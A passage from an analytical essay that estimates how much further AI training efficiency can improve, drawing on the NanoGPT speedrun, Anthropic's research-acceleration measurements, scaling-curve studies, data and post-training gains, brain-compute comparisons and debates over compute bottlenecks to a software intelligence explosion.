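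In orders of magnitude, the gain rose from 0.48 to 1.72. A 52-fold speedup equals nearly three successive 4-fold speedups, so a person who kept up the same pace would need about 11 to 23 hours, and probably longer in practice.

The rise shows that the task can be sped up at least 52-fold, but not how gains shrink near the limit. Every Claude model starts from the original code, so Mythos Preview did not have to improve on a program that Opus 4 had already optimised. The scores therefore reflect the models' growing ability. In the speedrun, each record builds on earlier improvements, so the records show how much was still left to gain.

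The size of the speedup also depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic itself warns. If the correctness checks required exactly the same operations in the same number format, the model could only raise utilisation, and a 52-fold speedup would mean that the original code used less than 2% of the hardware's peak speed. If the checks also allowed models to reduce the arithmetic, the original code could have run closer to that peak. Anthropic also warns that the figure is not a real-world training speedup, and considers the comparison between models, and with a skilled person, more informative.

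Another Anthropic experiment tested whether a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one, a research task with a measured ceiling. The floor was the weak model's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

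By that measure, the agents had almost exhausted the task. Yet their method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products, so work remained on the broader problem of supervising strong models. This is one of the clearest cases of a narrow task running out of gains before a broader one, though the ceiling was a reference score chosen by people, not a proven limit.

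### Development as a whole

The broadest available measure is how fast a company develops AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports no sign in the company's own measurements that AI had lastingly doubled the speed of development. It describes the model as far from replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. In July, Anthropic had also concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

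Between the 52-fold speedup and this missing factor of two lie some measures of intermediate breadth:

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program | 52× the starting code | April 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8× the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output | 4× their output without AI | March 2026 |
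| Pace of AI development | No sustained 2× acceleration due to AI | September 2026 |

The results get smaller as the measures get broader, but the four results are not on the same scale. The first compares two programs, and the last compares two rates of progress. Suppose a company normally makes its training three times more efficient each year. Doubling that pace would mean a ninefold gain every year, because the company would make two years' progress in one. Making one program 52 times faster is a single improvement and doesn't necessarily change the pace.

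The middle rows probably also overstate productivity. Anthropic says that lines of code measure quantity more than quality, so the eightfold figure is almost certainly too high. The fourfold figure is the median estimate from 130 employees, and the company expects that the true value was somewhat lower.

Even if people's output truly quadrupled, the overall pace of development could less than double. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if the work that became four times faster had taken less than two thirds of development time and the rest took as long as before. At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has already become one such bottleneck.

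Anthropic's finding about its own pace is partly a matter of judgement, since nobody can observe how fast the company would have developed AI without AI's help. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July system card, thezvi objected that the tests of autonomous work were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". A test is saturated when models already score near the maximum, so it can no longer detect improvement, and these narrow tests reached that point before they could settle how much AI had sped up the company's development as a whole.

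The September finding had some outside support. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It tested the model over ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic reported that external testing agreed with its conclusion. METR called its evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

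### Why breadth is hard to isolate

The starting point seems to matter more than breadth in these cases. Anthropic's training-code task and the open speedrun both cover a whole small training program. Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's code 52-fold, while the speedrun record improved only 1.06-fold between May and June 2026, though it had improved 35-fold from its 2024 baseline.

AlphaEvolve's kernel is an exception because it started from a rule that experts had written for real use. Its 23% gain shows that a narrow task can still have room for improvement after experts have worked on it. But Google chose to publish this success. A fair sample would also include any kernels that AlphaEvolve failed to improve, and even one of these could lower the average gain considerably.

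Whether one task runs out of gains sooner than another also depends on how much work each gain took, and these cases measure work in different units. The only figure for the kernel is days of automated experiments. Prime Intellect counted chip-hours for its agents but not the hours people spent on the methods the agents borrowed. Anthropic gives working hours for a person who reaches a 4-fold speedup, but no comparable figure for the model that reached 52-fold. A 23% gain after a few days of search and a 13% gain after three months of open competition could therefore come from tasks that are equally far from their limits.

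## What can frontier training still improve that a small task cannot?

Companies that train frontier models can improve their data, keep training a model after it has learned to predict text, and use methods that help only in very large runs. The NanoGPT speedrun excludes most of these gains. Researchers disagree about how large the gains are, partly because most public experiments are more than a hundred thousand times smaller than today's frontier runs.

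### Methods that help more at larger scale

A scale-dependent improvement is a change of method whose benefit grows with training computation. The main historical example is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper led by Hans Gundlach, compares the two.

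Gundlach's team trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss, L, that each reached with C FLOP of training. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the curves are:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

On logarithmic scales both are straight lines, and the Transformer's line is steeper. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's computation shows how much more the LSTM needs. If the Transformer uses C FLOP, the LSTM needs more by a factor of about:

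7.68 × 10^(−5) × C^0.328

This factor roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

| Transformer's computation | Loss reached | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP | 14 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.77 | 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 63 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 280 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 |

The speedrun's three-minute record took about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, and the formula gives a ratio of about 50 at that scale. For a 2023 frontier run, which Gundlach's team estimates at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it gives about 1,400. If someone had invented the Transformer during a contest of the speedrun's size, the contest would have shown less than a twentieth of the gain available at the frontier.

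Most improvements the team tested did not behave like this. Changing the optimiser from plain gradient descent to AdamW, a standard choice today, saved about the same factor at every scale. Such gains can carry over from small tasks, and Muon moved from the speedrun to much larger models.

Small differences in slope are hard to detect, though. The curve for a modern Transformer has an exponent of −0.093 and the curve for the early one has −0.089, which the team treats as practically the same. If the fitted curves are taken literally, the modern version is 1.1 times as efficient at 10^16 FLOP and twice as efficient at 10^22. Speedrun entrants would have little reason to notice such a small difference in slope.

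Researchers might reject a useful method because it makes a small model slightly worse. The opposite mistake is also common. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach's team wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model to measure how much it contributes. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they compared how much computation it took to train each version to a loss of 5.3.

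Each change gave a small gain on its own. Normalisation keeps numbers inside the model at a steady size, and doing it before each layer's calculation instead of after made training 1.87 times as efficient. The AdamW optimiser gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

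The gains also overlapped, so at this scale, multiplying separately measured gains greatly overstates their combined effect. Including the switch from the LSTM, the separate estimates multiplied to 21.7, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was a factor of 3.55, and the measured gain was a factor of 1.33.

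Some improvements were too hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other research. Better data might give a factor of 3 and better tokenisation a factor of 1.6. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, might give another factor of 2. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these make about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

Extrapolating the scaling curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP closes most of the gap. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between larger models and more text gives a factor of 3.7, though by the team's formula it would give only about 1.1 at the speedrun's scale. The other improvements give a factor of 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate.

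The Transformer accounts for 72% of this total in logarithmic terms. Ho and colleagues had credited it with about 20% of the gains, using a single factor of 7, but warned that this could be too low if the Transformer also made larger runs more productive.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from small experiments to the 2023 frontier run, which was about five orders of magnitude larger. Its Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and its LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% can move the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930.

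Another weakness is that far fewer researchers have worked out how to scale LSTMs than Transformers, so better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper. On the other hand, Gundlach's team may have underestimated the gains from newer methods. The team assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with computation. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

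The experiments support the view that large runs can benefit from improvements that barely help small tasks, but they don't show how many such improvements remain undiscovered. A single new design with a steeper curve could greatly raise the limit on what frontier training can achieve, though only the Transformer had an effect of that size in the period Gundlach's team studied.

### Better data

The speedrun fixes the training text, so no record can come from choosing better text. Even without that rule, the contest would not be a good test of data, because the target is a loss on FineWeb's web pages. A model trained on textbooks might answer questions better but predict ordinary web pages worse. Researchers who compare datasets therefore have to test what the finished models can do.

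Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that people credit algorithms with many gains that come from data. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes mainly to a larger dataset aimed more closely at the skills that tests measure. He also points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earned roughly $1 billion a year, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. He admits he has no detailed evidence.

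Epoch AI's newsletter calls it plausible that better data explains most of the progress in training efficiency, but its author doubts that the numbers fully support this. Training on text written by other models is one of the most powerful ways to improve data, yet some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress. The author concludes that data and scale-dependent methods both matter and does not give a percentage for either.

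Millidge had suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

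At the largest scale, newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two factors. Much of the benefit from better data therefore seems to overlap with the benefit from better recipes, even though the combined effect on test scores was close to the sum of the two separate effects.

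The data gain could be larger or smaller at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved results when compute was low but worsened them when there was enough compute. However, that study left out new text from human experts and AI-generated text, which frontier developers also use.

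### Getting more from the same text

Results on a fixed dataset can still improve a great deal if computation is unlimited. NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by the research company Q Labs, gives entrants 100 million tokens of FineWeb and lets them train for as long as they like. The lowest validation loss wins. Entrants usually train for many epochs, or passes through the text, and combine the predictions of several models.

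In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. A group of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from one billion. By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had raised the gain to about 12.9-fold.

Their method produces many different models without training each from scratch:

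- The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, repeatedly rises and falls. When it is low, the model settles, and the program saves a copy. Raising it again pushes the model towards a different solution.
- After a few cycles, the model also learns from the predictions of the copy saved before it. Those predictions include the probabilities of plausible alternatives, whereas the text itself shows only the one token that came next.
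- The program uses a separate sample of text to decide how much weight each copy should have in the final prediction.

| Method | Epochs in total | Validation loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10× |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12× |
| q0, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9× |

Mandal and colleagues matched the 256-epoch baseline after about 56 epochs. Further training brought diminishing returns, since going from 256 to 960 epochs lowered the loss by just 0.016.

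This method would be useless in a contest scored by training time because it takes far more computation than the speedrun. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one epoch of a 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, twice as much as the entire three-minute speedrun. The 960-epoch run took about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1,900 times as much as the speedrun.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports similar gains. In tests with 200 million tokens, a combination of repeated passes, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from memorising), larger models and ensembles reduced the data needed by a factor of 5.17. A single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit and would cost much less to run.

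These results matter to frontier developers if they run short of good text before chips. Q Labs expects that shortage because computing power grows much faster than the supply of data. A developer with plenty of text and few spare chips would gain little, because the method saves data by using more computation. Nobody has yet shown the same data savings in a frontier-sized run.

### Training after pretraining

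Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. They may train it on human judgements of its answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Post-training can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. The speedrun ends when the model reaches a target validation loss, so these gains do not affect its result.

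Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. Another estimate is that the gain from early reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, is equivalent to about ten times more training computation on science and mathematics tests. Developers publish too little about the computation they use for post-training for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. Reasoning models also take more computation to run, because they write more text for each answer.

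Reinforcement learning probably helps large models more than small ones, because a model has to produce some correct answers before training can reinforce them. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, that chance is only 0.16%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. A contest that used GPT-2-sized models could therefore include a reinforcement-learning stage and still miss most of the benefit that larger models would get from it.

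Forethought considers this kind of scale dependence likely but finds no conclusive evidence. Pretraining researchers can compare methods by the FLOP each needs to reach a given loss. For reinforcement learning, there is no agreed measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, and the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

### New hardware and Byrnes's objection

Frontier developers face new engineering problems each time they change chips or model size. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the gains from solving them cannot grow exponentially forever. For a given set of hardware and a given training method, he thinks engineering might bring a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version, or perhaps 3-fold over one already improved for months. After that, developers run into fixed limits, such as full utilisation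 of the hardware and one-bit numbers.

He suspects that people often count this work twice. In one of his examples, a company with 60% utilisation buys more chips. Communication between the chips becomes harder, so utilisation drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, it now performs twice as many useful operations per second as before. Counting both a doubling of hardware and a 1.5-fold improvement in software would wrongly give a factor of three.

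Scale-dependent methods can also make progress look continuous. Byrnes imagines that Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers who switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models would seem to have made their algorithms another ten times as efficient by 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary Transformers.

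Apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction to model and data sizes, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He is therefore sceptical of Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. As a check, he divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into four rough factors:

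6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit, so the exact match proves little. Still, Patel and Han later measured gains of a similar size, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes, though their two gains overlapped. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience training language models.

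The speedrun is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's estimate, because by early 2025 it had already cut training tokens 13.7-fold, more than the tenfold gain he allows for learning algorithms since 2018. Both figures could still be right, since many of the changes may work only in very short runs of one small model. But if most of them also work in frontier training, his estimate is too low.

Even if Byrnes is right about past progress, frontier training may still have a lot of room to improve. His argument mainly shows that a fast measured trend is poor evidence that many algorithms remain undiscovered. Better data and post-training can still bring large gains, and a new generation of chips gives engineers more to optimize. But an estimate of the limit on fixed hardware should leave out any gain that depends on buying those chips.

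### Kwa's guess of 100-fold

Thomas Kwa guesses that frontier training might still be sped up perhaps 100-fold. His guess combines the speedrun's early 15-fold speedup with a further gain from larger scale, which would have to be about 6.7-fold. That is modest compared with the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew about 27-fold between the speedrun's scale and the 2023 frontier, according to the fitted curves. Improvements that save the same factor at every scale would provide no extra gain from scale.

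The guess also assumes that frontier developers have as much left to optimise as the speedrun had at its start, which Kwa himself doubted. He quoted Karpathy as saying that many optimisations had yet to be made to the baseline code and that people had not yet tried hard to tune the training. Frontier developers have spent years and large budgets optimising their training.

A later starting point gives a much lower figure. The speedrun reached three minutes in January 2025 and has become only about 2.3 times faster since then. With the same allowance for scale, a frontier developer at that stage could expect about a 15-fold gain, plus whatever better data and post-training might add.

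## How far is frontier training from its limit?

In March 2025 Forethought estimated that better software could make frontier training about a trillion times more efficient, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). In August 2025 it estimated a gain of 6 to 16 OOMs. The first few OOMs come from comparing AI training with human learning. The rest come from guesses about how far a learning system could surpass the human brain.

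### The March 2025 estimate

Nobody can calculate the least computation that frontier training requires, so Forethought starts from a system that already seems to learn with less, a human being. It assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

One H100 has a 16-bit peak of almost exactly 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would take 30 years to do the same amount of arithmetic, and the speedrun's eight chips would take about four years.

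| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime learning | 10^15 × 10^9 | 10^24 FLOP |
| Training a future "GPT-6" | Assumed | 10^29 FLOP |
| Gap between the two | 29 − 24 | 5 OOMs |
| Room for improvement beyond human learning | Guessed | 4–10 OOMs |
| Total | 5 + 4 to 5 + 10 | 9–15 OOMs, midpoint 12 |

The figure for GPT-6 assumes that training computation would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but training it probably took far less than 10^29 FLOP. Forethought later cited an Epoch AI projection that the largest AI company could reach that amount by the end of the decade.

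The estimate therefore measures headroom from a hypothetical model. If developers built an equally capable model with 10^27 FLOP, the gap to human learning would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three, because they would already have made two orders of magnitude of the predicted gains.

### The August 2025 estimate

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden start from an AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than human learning, and widen this gap to 2–6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty. They add 4–10 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, which puts the total distance to the limit at 6–16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11.

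The second part combines seven possible gains:

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
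| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination between AI systems than between people | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |

People spend at most about eight hours a day on focused learning, so an AI system that studied all day would gain a factor of three. To estimate the factor for differences between people, Davidson and Houlden guess that doubling the brain's computation adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to 2^(100/30), or about ten times the computation.

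The arguments about other factors are looser. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse (a connection between two neurons) changes according to what happens near it, whereas a training program can adjust every parameter according to its effect on the final error. But chips have their own constraints, such as the time they take to fetch numbers from memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

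Multiplying all the low factors gives about 7,300, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10.

Davidson and Houlden's cut for overlap between the gains lowers the estimate by about two OOMs, though they had no measurement of the overlap. If the seven gains were independent and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range in OOMs, their total would average about 9 OOMs and would usually lie between 7 and 11. The midpoint of the range that Davidson and Houlden used is 7.

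They also express the result as 6–16 years of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. That growth comes from both bigger training runs and better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that better software alone reduces the computation needed for a given capability several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. If software progress were threefold a year, 11 OOMs would take 23 years.

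### Is the brain short of data?

The largest factor in the table, up to 100,000, comes from research on language models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that a model uses its training computation best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that it takes in one data point per second, or 10^9 in 30 years. By this count, the brain has 100,000 parameters for every data point.

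The loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β shows how much extra compute this would take for a language model. With the constants from the Chinchilla paper, a model with 10^14 parameters trained on 10^9 tokens has an avoidable loss of about 1.25, of which 0.007 comes from the model's limited size and the rest from the shortage of data. A model with about 255 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, 4.7 OOMs less than the 6 × 10^23 FLOP the first model needs. Tamay Besiroglu's calculation for Forethought gave 4.5 OOMs.

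Taken literally, this means that a model twice the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on less text than Karpathy's 2024 baseline, could match a human brain, but no model of that size comes close. Either people learn far more from each data point than the formula predicts, or they take in far more than one data point per second.

Davidson and Houlden warn that the best ratio for a brain might be completely different. They still find it very plausible that the brain is short of data, since no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. That argument could support the low end of their range, a factor of ten, but the high end depends on the formula. Without it, the seven upper limits would add up to 10 orders of magnitude instead of 14.

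### More capability or less computation

In the speedrun, people try to reach a fixed result with less computation. Davidson and Houlden instead ask how much more capable a model could become with the same training computation. They express this gain as the extra computation needed to match it without better software.

They expect much less room for improvement in the speedrun's direction, which is reaching a fixed level of performance with less computation. No method could train a human-level AI system with only the computation that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network, but there is no equally obvious limit on how capable a model trained with 10^28 FLOP could become.

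Davidson and Houlden report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. A further 6–16 orders of magnitude would far exceed those gains. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader pointed out that matching GPT-2 with less computation is the kind of gain that has less room to continue. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a distant limit.

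A better test would be to train the best possible model today with the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to match it. Davidson knew of no such data.

### Starting from a real model

A published training estimate can replace the hypothetical GPT-6. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Compared with human learning, that is:

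log₁₀(5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^24) ≈ 2.7 OOMs

This measures the gap correctly only if Grok 4 learned as much as a person does in 30 years. If it learned less, the same methods would need more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to match a person, and the gap would be larger than 2.7 OOMs. If it learned more, they would need less, and the gap would be smaller.

Grok 4 could answer questions in more subjects than any one person has studied, but it could not replace a human researcher. More than a year later, Anthropic still described Claude Opus 5.5 as far from replacing its own research staff. Nobody knows how to weigh broad knowledge against the ability to do a job, so the estimate of 2.7 orders of magnitude could be too high or too low.

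Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by considering a future system defined as able to do the job. They also assume that a FLOP is as useful in the system as in an expert's brain. But such a system would probably know much more than one researcher. If it could replace 1,000 specialists who had each learned something different, their combined lifetime learning would come to 10^27 FLOP, only one order of magnitude less than the assumed training run. That comparison is too generous to the AI system, because it counts the years each specialist spent learning the same basics 1,000 times.

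### How much does a brain compute?

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is uncertain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks this rate is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. His main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

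Over 30 years, that range becomes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. An AI training run of 10^28 FLOP is 2 to 6 OOMs larger, the same range that Davidson and Houlden use. They meant their range to cover uncertainty about the AI training run too, so their range should probably be wider.

Estimates scaled up to the whole brain from neural networks that imitate the retina are higher, at 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second, although Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP per second. At 10^21, a human lifetime would amount to 10^30 FLOP, and people would learn less efficiently than the AI system in the August estimate.

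The true requirement could also be much lower. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. The count doesn't show whether fewer would be enough. If a computer could match the brain with 10^13 FLOP per second, human-level learning might take only 10^22 FLOP, and training would have more room to improve.

His estimate also assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Without a learning method as good as the brain's, a computer fast enough to run a brain-like system might need far more than 30 years of computation to train one.

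### What a newborn inherits

People do not start learning from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the newborn brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains how the researcher Ajeya Cotra accounted for this when she estimated the computation needed for transformative AI. Her lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs as it matures, while her evolution anchor counts all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons.

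Cotra puts the second figure at about 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* gives two lower figures as upper bounds, 2 × 10^40 FLOP from the calories animals consumed and 6 × 10^40 FLOP from the energy their brains used. Even 2 × 10^40 is about 12 OOMs more than the training run in the August estimate. If all this computation counted as human training, the comparison with people would no longer show any room for improvement.

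Whether to count evolution's computation depends on what humans inherit from it. Speedrun contributors spend many hours on test runs, but the clock measures only the final run. Evolution's work resembles those test runs if it mainly produced a good learning method, because programmers could in principle write that method into their code and a model could use it without repeating the search. If evolution instead supplied a large amount of knowledge, an AI system would have to get that knowledge from somewhere, and 10^24 FLOP would understate the computation needed to learn it.

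The genome is too small to specify every connection in an adult brain. Forethought puts the genome's capacity at no more than about 10^9 bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Lifetime learning also has far more opportunities than evolution to store information. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* assumes two brain updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation.

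Even so, a few well-chosen bits could make learning much easier, for example by making a baby pay attention to faces and speech. In *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines*, one participant argues that most of the brain learns its connection strengths from experience, and another replies that an adult brain is the product of evolution as well as learning. An AI developer who doesn't know what evolution built in may have to use a lot of computation to find it. That extra computation would lower the practical ceiling, even if a finished method could learn with 10^24 FLOP.

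### The guesses beyond the brain

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the gain from a better learning algorithm at 3–30 times. One reader asked why it shouldn't be 300 times or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The reader also worried that a long paper with formal modelling would make such numbers look better supported than they were.

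Davidson conceded much of this. He had asked people how learning might improve on the brain and to guess how large the gains would be. He called the figure for fundamental improvements "especially ungrounded" and thought he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limit. He also thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

He still defended the list as evidence. The interviews produced several important ways to improve on the brain when they could have produced none, and readers can check the reasoning behind some of the numbers. This is a fair defence of the claim that people are not at the limit, but it gives much less support to any particular upper bound.

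Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give another reason to expect room above human level. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the best possible. People also differ widely in ability, with no sign of a limit at the top. We can't tell from either argument whether the remaining room is 2 orders of magnitude or 10.

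### Could software get there without more chips?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that software could improve this much on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, so if chips limit the number of experiments, adding more automated researchers eventually stops helping.

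How soon this happens depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of one input holds back the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say that if AI research had a similar elasticity, accelerating progress from software alone would stop after less than one order of magnitude. They admit that their evidence is poor and can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

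In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson tries to reconstruct the argument with a standard economic formula:

Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the L term disappears and Y approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6, so even unlimited research labour could make progress only about six times faster.

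This limits the speed of progress, so it does not contradict a ceiling 12 OOMs away. Software might still improve by many OOMs, but slowly, or only as companies added chips. Erdil and Barnett mainly question whether progress would keep accelerating on the way there.

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. At −0.2, the maximum speed would be 32 times today's, and at 0 there would be no maximum. He points out that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. He adds that they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also questions the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research is below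 1, since extra labour could make up for fewer experiments by designing and selecting them more carefully.

More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A sceptic could answer that the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and these don't need less compute as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress.

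He concludes that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop an acceleration early on, but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware.

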